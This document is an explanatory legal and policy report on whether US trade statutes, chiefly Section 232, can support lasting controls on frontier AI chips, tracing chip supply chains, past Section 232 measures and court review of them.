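# National security trade statutes as a legal basis for governing frontier AI compute

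## Why chips crossing borders give governments a hold on AI

Developers train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models, on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. American firms design most of these chips and American data centres are the biggest buyers, but factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan do most of the manufacturing. The hardware therefore crosses at least one border, and usually several, before anyone uses it. United States law gives the President and the Commerce Department several ways to tax, limit or license goods at a border for national security reasons. The main one for imports is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which President Trump used in January 2026 to place a 25% duty on a narrow set of AI chips. Whether such laws can support real and lasting controls on AI depends first on some facts about the chips.

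Frontier compute usually means the advanced chips and data centres that do this work. An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A general-purpose processor handles many kinds of instruction, a few at a time, while an accelerator performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation.

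### What makes chips easy to count and withhold

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and chips. Governments cannot recall data or algorithms once copies spread, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make chips a good means of governing AI. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Chip speed is measurable, so officials can write a threshold into a rule and check goods against it. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a rule that binds those firms affects nearly everyone downstream.

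*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that chips are a strong point of control, but argues that a government can rule out covert, dangerous development only if it has accounted for nearly all of them and can verify that they are being used for something else. That standard is hard to meet because chips are small and valuable, and smugglers already move them. Partly for that reason, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends location verification, which checks where a chip physically is. Governments' hold on AI could also weaken if AI comes to need a different kind of hardware.

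### Total processing performance

American chip rules express speed as total processing performance, or TPP. The annex to the January 2026 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), in the Federal Register, contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

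MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation computes D = A × B + C, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. It is counted as two operations on datasheets, a multiplication and an addition, which is why there is a factor of 2. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied, and longer numbers are more precise.

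Because a datasheet figure usually includes the factor of 2, the calculation is often just speed times bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900. If a chip's score varies by bit length, the highest one counts. The formula excludes the larger figures that datasheets also print for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros.

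TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, which a chip held back by slow memory never gets near. This is presumably why the January proclamation pairs its TPP bands with bands for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory. TPP also doesn't account for how many chips the buyer will connect, and for a frontier model the size of the cluster matters at least as much. A regulator concerned with training runs therefore needs to know both the TPP of the chips and how many there are.

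### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell data-centre chips in California. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints the circuits on silicon wafers, either in Taiwan or, since October 2025, at its plant near Phoenix, Arizona. According to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, from the technology site Tom's Hardware, TSMC's American plants send all their output to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a working accelerator. There TSMC mounts two large compute dies on a slab of silicon beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea, or from Micron's in Taiwan and Japan.

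The parts of an AI accelerator cross several borders before the accelerator is assembled, and each shipment is an export under the law of the country it leaves. United States export rules can also apply, because they cover certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, as well as re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. A chip sent from Taiwan to Malaysia may need an American export licence even if it never enters the United States. An export licence is the government's permission to send particular goods or technology to a particular destination or buyer.

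The finished chip next goes onto a circuit board and into a server. Some of that assembly happens in Taiwan and a great deal in Mexico, and Foxconn and Wistron have plants planned or under way in Texas. Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary, expanded its production of servers for American data centres in Ciudad Juárez in 2024 and 2025, according to the Dallas Fed. If the Blackwell goes there, the server containing it becomes an American import when it crosses the bridge to El Paso.

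For imports, the government can use a tariff, a quota or an import licence. A tariff, or duty, is a tax the importer pays, usually a percentage of the goods' value. A quota caps the quantity that may enter in a given period. An import licence is a permit that goods need to enter, and officials can attach conditions to it. The licence is the closest fit for AI governance, since a tariff on its own only makes compute more expensive and a quota only makes it scarcer.

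Whichever tool officials choose, they have to describe the goods correctly. Customs codes include one for graphics processors, the family to which Nvidia's accelerators belong. But *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found that American imports under that code fall far below what TSMC's output for Nvidia would imply, and suggests that the chips probably arrive inside other products. The paper instead tracks AI hardware through the codes for servers, server baseboards, and parts such as graphics cards. Monthly trade figures are consistent with this explanation. In July 2026, imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion and of computer accessories by $6.6 billion, but imports of semiconductors rose by only $1.2 billion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). A rule that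 covered only loose chips would miss most of the compute. The January proclamation avoids this by covering any article under the three server and parts codes that contains a chip of the right speed.

Once a server is installed in a rack in Virginia, there is no border crossing left for trade law to regulate. Import law can still cover later use through an end-use exemption, which is relief from a duty that depends on what the importer will do with the goods. The January duty, for instance, spares chips for large American data centres, so an importer who claims that relief tells customs how the chips will be used. If the owner later ships the server abroad, that is an export and may need a licence. If the owner instead rents it over the internet to a customer in another country, the customer gets computing power without any goods leaving the United States, so rules written for shipments are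 poorly suited to remote access.

### How much crosses, and how little America makes

The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the customs category that includes AI servers, in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). Taiwan and Mexico supply most of them. The Mexican bank Banamex put Taiwan's share of server imports at 36% and Mexico's at 34.5% for the same six months (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*). *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026), a trade-law blog post, estimates Mexico's share at 40%. Total US goods imports reached $365.3 billion in October, the highest monthly figure since the series began in 1992. Capital goods, which include computers and chips, accounted for 64% of that month's rise (Osmonbekov,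 2026, *Trump, the trade deficit and AI*).

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that opposes chip duties, calculated from census data that the number of processing units arriving from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. Its report, *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), uses these figures to argue that tariffs would only push prices higher. The figures also matter for government control of AI, because fewer, more expensive machines are easier to count. But the category includes ordinary servers, so products that have nothing to do with AI may account for some of the fall.

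The proclamation in the Federal Register records the Commerce Secretary's finding that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The 10% figure covers all chips, including cheap ones for cars and appliances. The share is lower for frontier accelerators, since no Blackwells are finished in the United States as long as all of TSMC's advanced packaging stays in Taiwan. According to Bloomberg data in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Asian supply chain hits 90 percent of production costs*, Asian suppliers account for about 90% of Nvidia's production costs, up from about 65% a year earlier.

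So far the US government has used this hold lightly. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, calculated that AI-related goods faced an effective tariff of 4.5% in 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods, because exemptions covered about 69% of the AI-related goods. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, adds that this had changed little by May 2026. The administration wants the data centres built, and taxing their main input makes that harder.

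### The statutes and the courts

A president usually acts on imports by proclamation, a formal published document that exercises a power Congress has granted. A trade proclamation typically rewrites part of the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official list of product codes and duty rates. It needs a statute behind it, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to lay duties and to regulate foreign commerce. Five statutes matter most for chips:

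- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President "adjust" imports of an article after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten to impair national security.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main American law for licensing exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.
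- Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States Trade Representative answer unfair foreign trade practices with duties or other restrictions.
- Section 122 of the same Act lets the President impose an import surcharge of up to 15%, for no more than 150 days unless Congress extends it, to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs Section 232 investigations and export licensing, so one agency reviews both chip imports and chip exports.

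The statute the government uses largely determines which court hears a challenge. Suits over tariffs and other import restrictions go to the U.S. Court of International Trade and then, on appeal, to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Challenges to export controls, and to most other federal regulation, normally start in a federal district court and go on appeal to a regional court of appeals. The Supreme Court can review decisions from either appeals court.

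### Lawful and lasting

Any control on compute that rests on these laws has to be lawful and has to last, and meeting one requirement does not help with the other. Courts decide whether a control is lawful by asking whether Congress granted the power, whether officials followed the required steps, and whether the Constitution forbids the measure. Even a lawful control may not last, because a later president can revoke a proclamation with a signature and trade negotiators can bargain a duty away.

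Importers paid the emergency tariffs of 2025 for most of a year before the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful in February 2026. The government then brought many of them back, as Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion* noted, so the policy continued without its original legal basis. By contrast, no court has disturbed the data-centre exemption from the January duty, but its future has been uncertain since the summer. A government review of the market for data-centre chips was due by 1 July, and Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found it still unpublished in late August. By October the CCIA was warning that the exemption might not survive the next round of duties.

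A short duration may matter little for a tariff meant to bring a trading partner into negotiations, but it is a much bigger problem for a safety condition. A safety condition is a requirement about security, testing, location or reporting that must be met before chips may enter or leave a country, or run. Data centres take years to plan and build, and if a reporting duty lapses after eighteen months, officials will have a record of one generation of chips but not the next.

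The supply route will also change. Amkor expects to start packaging chips in Arizona in early 2028, SK hynix plans to package memory in Indiana from the second half of that year, and TSMC has promised advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029. An accelerator that took this route to a server plant in Texas would not be an import, even if some of its memory was.

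## What Section 232 allows and how it has been used since the oil quotas

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 (19 U.S.C. 1862) is the law behind the January 2026 duty on AI chips. Most of its text covers procedure, such as who may ask for an investigation, whom the Commerce Secretary must consult, and how many days each official has. It describes the President's power in only a few words. If imports of an article threaten national security, the President decides what action is needed "to adjust the imports". Presidents have treated those words as covering quotas, import licences, embargoes, fees, negotiated limits, tariffs and, since April 2026, a tariff rate that depends on what a company charges for its medicines.

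### From request to proclamation

The head of any federal department or any "interested party", such as a manufacturer or a trade association, can request an investigation, and the Commerce Secretary can open one without a request. Once a request arrives, the Secretary must start "immediately". The regulations in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Section 232 Investigations* (2001) require private applicants to supply figures on imports, domestic output, jobs and defence contracts (BIS went by that name until 2002). But a request doesn't have to meet any threshold before the government spends money on it. Fefer, Hammond and colleagues (2021), in *Section 232 Investigations*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) study, suggested that Congress might add one.

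The Commerce Secretary must notify the Secretary of Defense and consult the Pentagon on questions of method and policy, but does not need its agreement. Public hearings are optional. In the 2018 steel and aluminium cases, the Pentagon accepted that unfairly traded imports were a threat but reported that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American output of each metal, and the tariffs went ahead.

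Within 270 days, the Secretary must send the President a report on whether the article is being imported "in such quantities or under such circumstances" that it threatens to impair national security. Quantity covers the complaint that cheap imports are driving domestic producers out of business. Circumstances can cover who is selling the article or what is inside it, even if the volume is small. A finding about the safety or security of AI chips would have to rest mostly on circumstances, since the concern is not that the United States imports too many of them.

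Subsection (d) lists the factors that the Secretary and the President must consider. The defence factors include the production the military is likely to need and whether domestic industry has the capacity, workers, materials and investment to supply it. Officials must also "recognize the close relation" between economic welfare and national security, and weigh the unemployment, lost government revenue and lost skills that result when imports displace domestic goods. They may consider any other relevant factor.

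Section 232 also lists the "quantities, availabilities, character, and use" of imported goods among the relevant factors, so officials may consider what an imported chip is for. But under the statute, use matters only so far as it affects domestic industries and the country's capacity to meet its security needs, which is a different question from whether a buyer trains AI models safely.

If the Secretary finds no threat, the process ends. Otherwise, the President has 90 days to decide whether to agree and, if so, to determine the "nature and duration" of the action. The Secretary's recommendations do not bind the President. The President must begin any action within 15 days of the decision and give Congress written reasons within 30. The law therefore allows at most 375 days from request to action.

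The President may instead choose to negotiate an agreement that limits imports into the United States or exports to it. If 180 days pass without such an agreement, or if an agreement fails to remove the threat, the President "shall" take other action, but the next paragraph of the statute lets the President decide against further action and publish the reasons.

Missing a Section 232 deadline carries no penalty, as the former Commerce official William Reinsch pointed out in *Section 232 Explained*, written in July 2026 for CSIS, a Washington think tank. He listed five reports as overdue, including the one on drones, which had been due in late March 2026.

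Commerce must also publish the parts of its report that are neither classified nor commercially confidential, but the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline. In December 2019 Congress ordered the first Trump administration by law to publish its report on car imports within 30 days, but the report did not come out until 2021, under the Biden administration. So importers can pay a duty for years without seeing the evidence behind it.

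### What the text leaves undefined

Congress never defined "national security" in Section 232. The factors listed in subsection (d) are not exhaustive, and the economic ones are broad enough to cover nearly any industry that competes with imports. Commerce's regulations, at least as of 2001, were slightly narrower. They directed officials to consider how foreign competition affects any domestic industry "essential to our national security", while the statute refers only to "individual domestic industries". This is a weak limit because Commerce can rewrite its regulations.

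Section 232 findings have varied widely between administrations. Before 2018 the government completed 26 cases and found no threat in 62% of them, according to a 2021 edition of the Congressional Research Service's brief. The second Trump administration found a threat in all nine cases it had concluded by September 2026. Reinsch thinks a link to security is easy enough to establish for most of these, debatable for trucks, and laughable for kitchen cabinets, which were included in the timber case. Some members of Congress have proposed narrowing the definition of national security to protection against foreign aggression, but defenders of the flexible wording argue that threats change faster than statutes do.

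The text is just as open on what it means to "adjust the imports". Subsection (a), which stops trade negotiators from cutting protection that security requires, refers to "duties or other import restrictions". Subsection (c), which gives the President the power to act, has no such list. The omission can be read as Congress leaving the choice of tools to the President, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that licence fees qualify. But the action must still adjust imports of the article "so that such imports" no longer threaten security, and a rule about how somebody runs a machine two years after it cleared customs does that indirectly at best.

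BIS has described the power more broadly. According to its *Section 232 Investigations* page, the President may adjust imports or take "other non-trade related actions as deemed necessary", but the quoted words are not in the subsection. A president can still use other powers to respond to a finding. For example, after an investigation of bearings that began in 1988, the government used a procurement rule to restrict military purchases of certain precision bearings to American suppliers, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962*.

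Section 232 does not define "derivatives" either. The word lets the President extend import restrictions on an article to products that contain it. In August 2025 President Trump extended the metal tariffs to the steel and aluminium in motorcycles and lawn mowers. This power is useful for governing AI chips, since most of them arrive inside servers.

Congress has enacted one import control that expressly depends on conduct, in the section after Section 232 in the Code. Under 19 U.S.C. 1864, the President may restrict imports by any person who violates a national security export control, which would fit chip smuggling well. But the section refers to an export control provision that Congress repealed in 2018, when it passed ECRA, and Congress has not updated the reference.

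### Oil: licences, fees and embargoes

The first programme began in March 1959, before Section 232 was enacted, when President Eisenhower used an earlier version of the clause to restrict imports of crude oil and petroleum products. Officials had found that cheap foreign oil was discouraging exploration at home. Importers needed a licence, and a quota limited how much they could bring in. The government divided the quota among domestic refiners, roughly in proportion to how much oil each one processed. Inland refiners with no use for foreign crude traded their allocations to coastal refiners for domestic oil.

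Of all the measures taken under Section 232, the oil import licences most resemble an import licence for chips. Entry depended on the importer's status as well as on the goods, and officials had to decide, firm by firm, who qualified. Presidents amended the 1959 proclamation more than forty times. President Nixon dropped the quotas in 1973 and charged fees for licences instead, and President Ford raised the fees in 1975. The licensing system lasted almost twenty-five years, through six changes of president, until December 1983, when President Reagan accepted the Energy Secretary's advice that it no longer served any purpose.

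In April 1980 President Carter imposed a fee on imported crude, designed to fall on petrol at about ten cents a gallon. The finding was the same as before, dependence on foreign oil, but the aim was to make Americans use less petrol. A federal court held the fee unlawful within weeks, and Congress abolished it by statute in June.

In November 1979, days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, Carter banned imports of Iranian oil. He lifted the ban in January 1981 as part of the settlement that freed the hostages. In March 1982 Reagan banned Libyan crude, and he kept the ban when he ended oil licensing the following year, on the ground that such imports were "inimical" to national security. A 1985 order extended it to refined products. Libyan oil returned to the American market only in 2004, when President George W. Bush lifted the wider sanctions.

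Both embargoes were aimed at the governments that earned money from the oil, not at the quantity imported, since a refinery can use Nigerian oil in place of Libyan oil. An importer could comply only by buying elsewhere. The embargoes are therefore precedent for using Section 232 to ban imports from a particular source outright, rather than tax them.

### Machine tools and the negotiated route

In 1983 American makers of machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts, petitioned for protection under Section 232. Commerce found that imports threatened national security, the only such finding outside petroleum between 1962 and 1995. Reagan did not act until 1986, when he chose to negotiate voluntary restraint agreements, in which foreign governments agreed to limit their exporters' sales. His administration also added a plan to make the domestic industry more competitive.

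The condition in this case fell on foreign governments. American importers had no new obligations but found fewer Japanese and Taiwanese machines for sale. The 1994 WTO Agreement on Safeguards then prohibited such arrangements and required members to phase out existing ones.

In 1988 Congress, annoyed at the delay in the machine-tool case, shortened the investigation from a year to 270 days and added the 90-day and 15-day limits and the 180-day negotiation clause. The earlier text allowed action "for such time" as the President deemed necessary. The present text requires the President to determine a duration but does not limit its length.

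Presidents then largely stopped using Section 232. Commerce found in 1999 that oil imports threatened national security, but President Clinton did not restrict them. In 2001 Commerce investigated iron ore and semi-finished steel and found no threat. No one opened another investigation for sixteen years.

### Metals: a tariff with a quarter of a million requests for relief

In March 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. Commerce had found that imports were keeping American mills from producing enough to stay viable, and it aimed for them to run at about 80% of capacity. The economic factors in subsection (d) allowed tariffs on that basis.

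The administration soon granted exceptions. Brazil and South Korea accepted quotas on steel in exchange for exemption from the tariff, and Argentina accepted quotas on both steel and aluminum. Australia got an exemption with no quota. Canada and Mexico got exemptions in 2019, after agreeing to a joint system for monitoring imports. The administration granted these partly because it wanted votes in Congress for its new trade agreement with the two countries.

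Individual companies could also apply for product exclusions, which exempted a particular product for a particular buyer, normally for a year. An applicant had to show that it could not get the metal it needed from an American producer. Reviewers at the International Trade Administration, another Commerce office, checked whether identical or substitute products were available, and domestic mills could object. Fefer and colleagues report that companies had filed 288,021 requests by February 2021. Commerce had granted 170,084 and denied 59,134, about three approvals for every denial. Another 44,325 had been rejected or withdrawn.

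The exclusions are a warning about administrative burden. The test was narrow, asking officials to judge whether a given grade of steel was on sale in the United States, yet it produced almost 290,000 files in under three years, several rounds of procedural repair, and complaints from members of Congress and Commerce's own inspector general. Judging whether a data centre meets a security standard is much harder, though far fewer companies would apply. The exclusions also covered only the purchase, so once the steel had entered the country, the buyer did not have to accept an audit or make any commitment about the factory.

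President Biden kept the tariffs and added more country deals. In February 2025 President Trump ended both the country exemptions and the product exclusions on the grounds that they "undermine" the tariffs' objectives, in words quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The duties rose to 25% on both steel and aluminum, and then to 50% in June 2025. The tariffs have lasted more than eight years, but the exemptions and exclusions were ended all at once, so AI rules that depend on an exemption from a duty could be ended just as abruptly.

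In April 2026 the President removed hundreds of products containing little metal from the tariff list and cut the rate to 10% for goods made from American metal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. He issued another proclamation in June. In July he ordered a programme under which companies that commit to building, expanding or refurbishing American smelters can qualify to import a matching quantity of primary aluminium on better terms, as Singh (2026) reported in *Trump says he signed proclamation to adjust tariffs on aluminum imports*.

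### 2025 and 2026: lower rates for companies that make commitments

The second Trump administration has opened 13 Section 232 investigations. Several led to ordinary tariffs: 50% on semi-finished copper products from August 2025, 25% on heavy trucks from November, and various rates on timber and furniture. For polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells and chips, the administration set a 15% tariff and minimum prices, due to start on 4 December 2026 (Casey, 2026, *US introduces 15% tariffs and minimum prices for polysilicon imports*). A minimum price directly controls the terms of a sale, but not what the buyer does with the goods afterward.

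Commerce completed an investigation of car imports during Trump's first term, but he imposed nothing then. Six years later, in 2025, he used the same finding to impose a 25% tariff, which suggests that a finding, like a duty, does not expire by itself. The measure also rewards domestic production by letting companies offset their duties on parts until 2030. The offset is 3.75% of the value of the cars a company assembles in the United States, so one that assembles $10 billion worth can reclaim up to $375 million.

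Medicines came next, and here the conditions became much more demanding. The proclamation of 2 April 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Pharmaceuticals and Pharmaceutical Ingredients Into the United States* (2026), sets a duty of 100% on patented drugs. Commerce had found that foreign plants made about 53% of the patented medicines distributed in the country, and that this left patients and the military exposed to a disruption abroad. A company can then bring its rate down:

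- A company with a plan to move production to the United States, which Commerce must approve, pays 20%. The rate returns to 100% on 2 April 2030.
- A company that also signs a pricing agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services pays nothing until 20 January 2029. These agreements tie American prices to what other rich countries pay.
- Products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Liechtenstein pay 15%, and British products 10%, whatever the company has promised. Generic drugs are exempt for now.

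Commerce monitors these agreements by requiring companies to file periodic reports on their progress. The Secretary can also require an outside auditor, and the duty rate can go up if a company falls short. If the government judges that a company committed fraud or deliberately misled it, the Secretary can reimpose the duty on past imports as well as future ones.

The pharmaceutical proclamation attaches a compliance regime to a tariff, with the same elements an AI safety condition would need: a standard, reporting, inspection and a penalty. One of its conditions, the pricing agreement, has little to do with where the drugs are made. The proclamation justifies these agreements on the ground that affordable medicine serves economic and security interests. If that reasoning holds, a commitment to secure model weights would seem to qualify too.

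The legal basis is less secure than the proclamation suggests. The proclamation invokes Section 232's negotiation clause, which describes agreements that limit imports or exports, and a promise to lower prices limits neither. It also argues that the statute authorises a "plan of action, with adjustments over time", of which agreements are one part. That is a plausible reading of the statutory phrase "nature and duration", but the longer wording is the President's. A company that signed to avoid a 100% duty also has little reason to challenge that reading in court.

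The August 2026 drone measure is closer in subject to AI. According to *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026), in the Federal Register, Commerce found the usual dependence on foreign suppliers. It also made a finding about the "character" of the goods, that the software in some foreign drones can send data back to the manufacturer, that operators cannot stop it, and that a foreign government could exploit the data.

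The tariff is 100% on drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms at take-off or have thermal cameras, and 25% on smaller drones without them. The rate is capped at 15% for products from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and a few other places, and at 10% for British products, but only if the importer certifies that "substantially all" the critical components and technology come from those places or the United States. The law firm Wiley, in *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and Their Parts*, advises importers that this requirement covers software as well as hardware. Importers who want the lower rates therefore have to know the product's supply chain.

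Drones that the Pentagon or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had cleared on security grounds by 2 September 2026 are exempt from the duty until February 2027. Companies that commit to start building American drone factories before 20 January 2029 can import parts and equipment duty-free during construction. They must submit reports, undergo audits and repay the duty in case of fraud.

A tariff is a weak tool for a safety regulator because a drone that leaks data to a foreign government can still enter if the importer pays. The FCC imposed the actual exclusion under another law in December 2025, when it put all foreign-made drones on its Covered List, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. Listing a device generally stops new models from getting the FCC authorisation they need for sale. The tariff added to that control, and Commerce has orders to align its factory programme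 with the FCC's approvals.

Fewer of the measures set conditions on importers' conduct than the long list of proclamations suggests. The oil licences determined who could import at all. The steel and aluminium exclusions set conditions on the purchase. The car offset rewards assembly in the United States, and the medicine, drone and smelter programmes require specific undertakings, most of which Commerce can audit. All of these except the oil licences work through price, so a company that refuses the condition can still import if it pays more. That extra cost matters less to a developer racing to build a frontier model than to a maker of lawn mowers.

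### Findings that led to no restriction

A finding of a threat does not oblige the President to restrict anything. Between 1962 and 2020, by Fefer and colleagues' count, the government opened 31 investigations, found a threat in 14 and acted in nine. The more recent cases without a duty or quota are these:

| Investigation | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 2018–19 | Threat, but the President did not concur | A working group |
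| Titanium sponge, 2019 | Threat | Negotiations |
| Transformers and electrical steel, 2020 | Threat | Mexico agreed to monitor its exports of electrical steel |
| Mobile cranes, 2020 | None | The petitioner withdrew |
| Vanadium, 2020 | No threat | Nothing |
| Permanent magnets, under Biden | Threat | Measures to strengthen supply chains |
| Critical minerals, 2025–26 | Threat | Monitoring and negotiations |
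| Aircraft and jet engines, 2025–26 | Threat | Negotiations |
| Wind turbines, 2025–26 | Threat | Negotiations |

The clearest case of a president rejecting a Section 232 finding involved uranium. Two mining companies had asked for a quota reserving a quarter of the American market for domestic uranium, and Commerce agreed that imports threatened national security. Power companies, which buy the fuel, objected to the cost, and in July 2019 President Trump declined to concur with the finding. Commerce did not publish its report at the time.

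The aircraft and minerals cases raise the same problem. American industry depends on the foreign goods, so a tariff would hurt the companies it was supposed to help. Reinsch sees the recent restraint as a sign that the administration has begun to recognize this. The problem is especially serious for AI accelerators, because no American factory yet finishes them.

The wind turbine case closed on 22 October 2026. Commerce cited radar interference and weaknesses that would let outsiders gain remote access to imported inverters, the devices that connect a turbine to the grid, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026). After the drone case, this was the second finding in three months to rest partly on the security of a product's electronics. The President ordered negotiations and no tariff. A robotics investigation closed the same way.

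### Who can change or end a measure

Section 232 sets no time limit on measures, unlike Section 122, which limits surcharges to 150 days. The President must set a duration, but usually orders that the duty continue until it is expressly reduced, modified or terminated. The conditions and reliefs attached to these duties are less durable, and several in the medicine and drone programmes expire or fall due on 20 January 2029, the last day of the current presidential term.

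The President can change a measure almost at will. Courts have given presidents a good deal of room over how late they may raise a duty under an old finding. Nobody doubts that a president may lower or end a duty, without having to hold a new investigation, consult importers or show that the threat has gone. A president could loosen or remove a safety condition in a proclamation in the same way.

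Congress can end any measure by passing a law. It has done so once for a Section 232 action, in June 1980, when it abolished Carter's oil fee over his veto. The President who imposed a measure will usually veto a bill to end it, so Congress realistically needs two-thirds of each chamber.

Lighter methods of checking Section 232 actions have not worked. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning agency rules, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that Commerce's report on copper was not a "rule" under that Act. In 2019 and 2020 Senator Grassley, then chairman of the Finance Committee, tried to draft a bill that would restore some control to Congress. He gave up because members disagreed about whether it should cover the existing metal tariffs and whether Congress should approve new ones or only be consulted. Some newer bills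 would also give Congress more control, while others would support the tariffs. H.R. 2873, for example, would write the existing Section 232 tariffs into law.

Section 232 has a special disapproval rule that covers only petroleum and petroleum products. Congress added it on 2 April 1980, the day Carter proclaimed his fee. Under the rule, an action to adjust these imports ceases to have effect once Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, worded as the statute prescribes. The resolution goes to the Ways and Means Committee in the House or the Finance Committee in the Senate, and no member may amend it, so Congress votes on a single question. Like a bill, it still needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. In 2019 some members proposed extending the rule to all imports (S. 365 and H.R. 1008), but Congress did not pass either bill. The rule therefore would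 not protect a resolution against a measure on chips from amendment.

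## How courts review Section 232 measures

Importers have challenged Section 232 measures on almost every available ground, and courts have nearly always sided with the government. By July 2021 federal courts had "almost uniformly rejected" the legal challenges to the first Trump administration's tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The Court of International Trade ruled against the President in cases about Turkish steel and imported nails, but the Federal Circuit reversed both rulings. The government's one clear loss came in 1980, over President Carter's petrol fee. The challengers won because of how the fee worked and did not need to disprove a threat to national security, so the ruling is especially useful to anyone designing controls on AI chips.

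### A test from a mushroom case

In 1980 Carter also put extra duties on mushrooms under the "escape clause" of the Trade Act of 1974. The clause lets a president restrict imports after the International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent federal agency, finds that they are seriously injuring an American industry. Maple Leaf Fish, a Canadian importer of frozen battered mushrooms, sued. About 97% of the imports in the customs category subject to the duties were canned, and the ITC had not specifically discussed injury to producers of frozen mushrooms.

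The Federal Circuit upheld the duty in *Maple Leaf Fish Co. v. The United States* (1985), which is still the source of the usual test. A court may intervene if the President clearly misread the statute, if officials committed a significant procedural violation, or if the President exceeded the power that Congress delegated. Courts do not review the President's findings of fact or motives. The judges favored restraint because trade relief affects foreign relations and because Congress had given the President very broad discretion over whether and how to act. They gave the ITC the same latitude, since its investigation existed to help the President decide.

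The government had argued for even less review. It claimed that courts could not overturn an ITC finding because of its reasoning if the agency had followed the correct procedure. Judge Cowen agreed with the result but wrote separately to reject that position. He thought that because Congress had required the ITC to report the basis for its finding, the agency had to give reasons that the President, importers and the public could follow. An argument similar to Cowen's could be made under Section 232, because Commerce must report its findings to the President.

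The Federal Circuit has since applied the *Maple Leaf* test to Section 232. A president who imposed a duty without a Commerce investigation would commit a significant procedural violation, and one who used a finding about steel to impose duties on coffee would exceed the delegated power. The rule against misreading the statute is harder to apply. It covers only clear misreadings, which implies that a president can be somewhat wrong about what the law means and still win.

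### What counts as adjusting imports

The Supreme Court has examined the scope of Section 232 at length only once, in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). In January 1975 the Treasury Secretary, who then had the role Commerce has now, investigated oil imports in ten days without a public hearing. President Ford accepted the finding that the imports threatened national security, raised the existing licence fees on imported oil, and added a supplemental fee of $1 a barrel that was to reach $3 by April. Eight states, ten utilities and a member of Congress sued four days later. An appeals court agreed that the President could cap the quantity of imported oil but not charge a fee on it.

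The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Marshall found nothing in the word "adjust" that limited the President to quotas. Since 1958 the law had let the President act because of the circumstances of importation as well as the quantity, and a quota may not work against a threat that has little to do with volume. Marshall quoted Representative Mills, who had told the House in 1958 that the use, availability and character of imports could endanger security. He also relied on Senator Millikin, a sponsor of the original 1955 clause, who had said it covered tariffs, quotas, import taxes and other restrictions. Congress had also re-enacted the clause in 1974, soon after President Nixon began charging licence fees, and had not objected to the fees.

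The Court ended its opinion by warning that its approval of the licence fee did not mean a president could take any action with "even a remote impact on imports". A licence fee acts directly on imports, as a quota does, but through their price.

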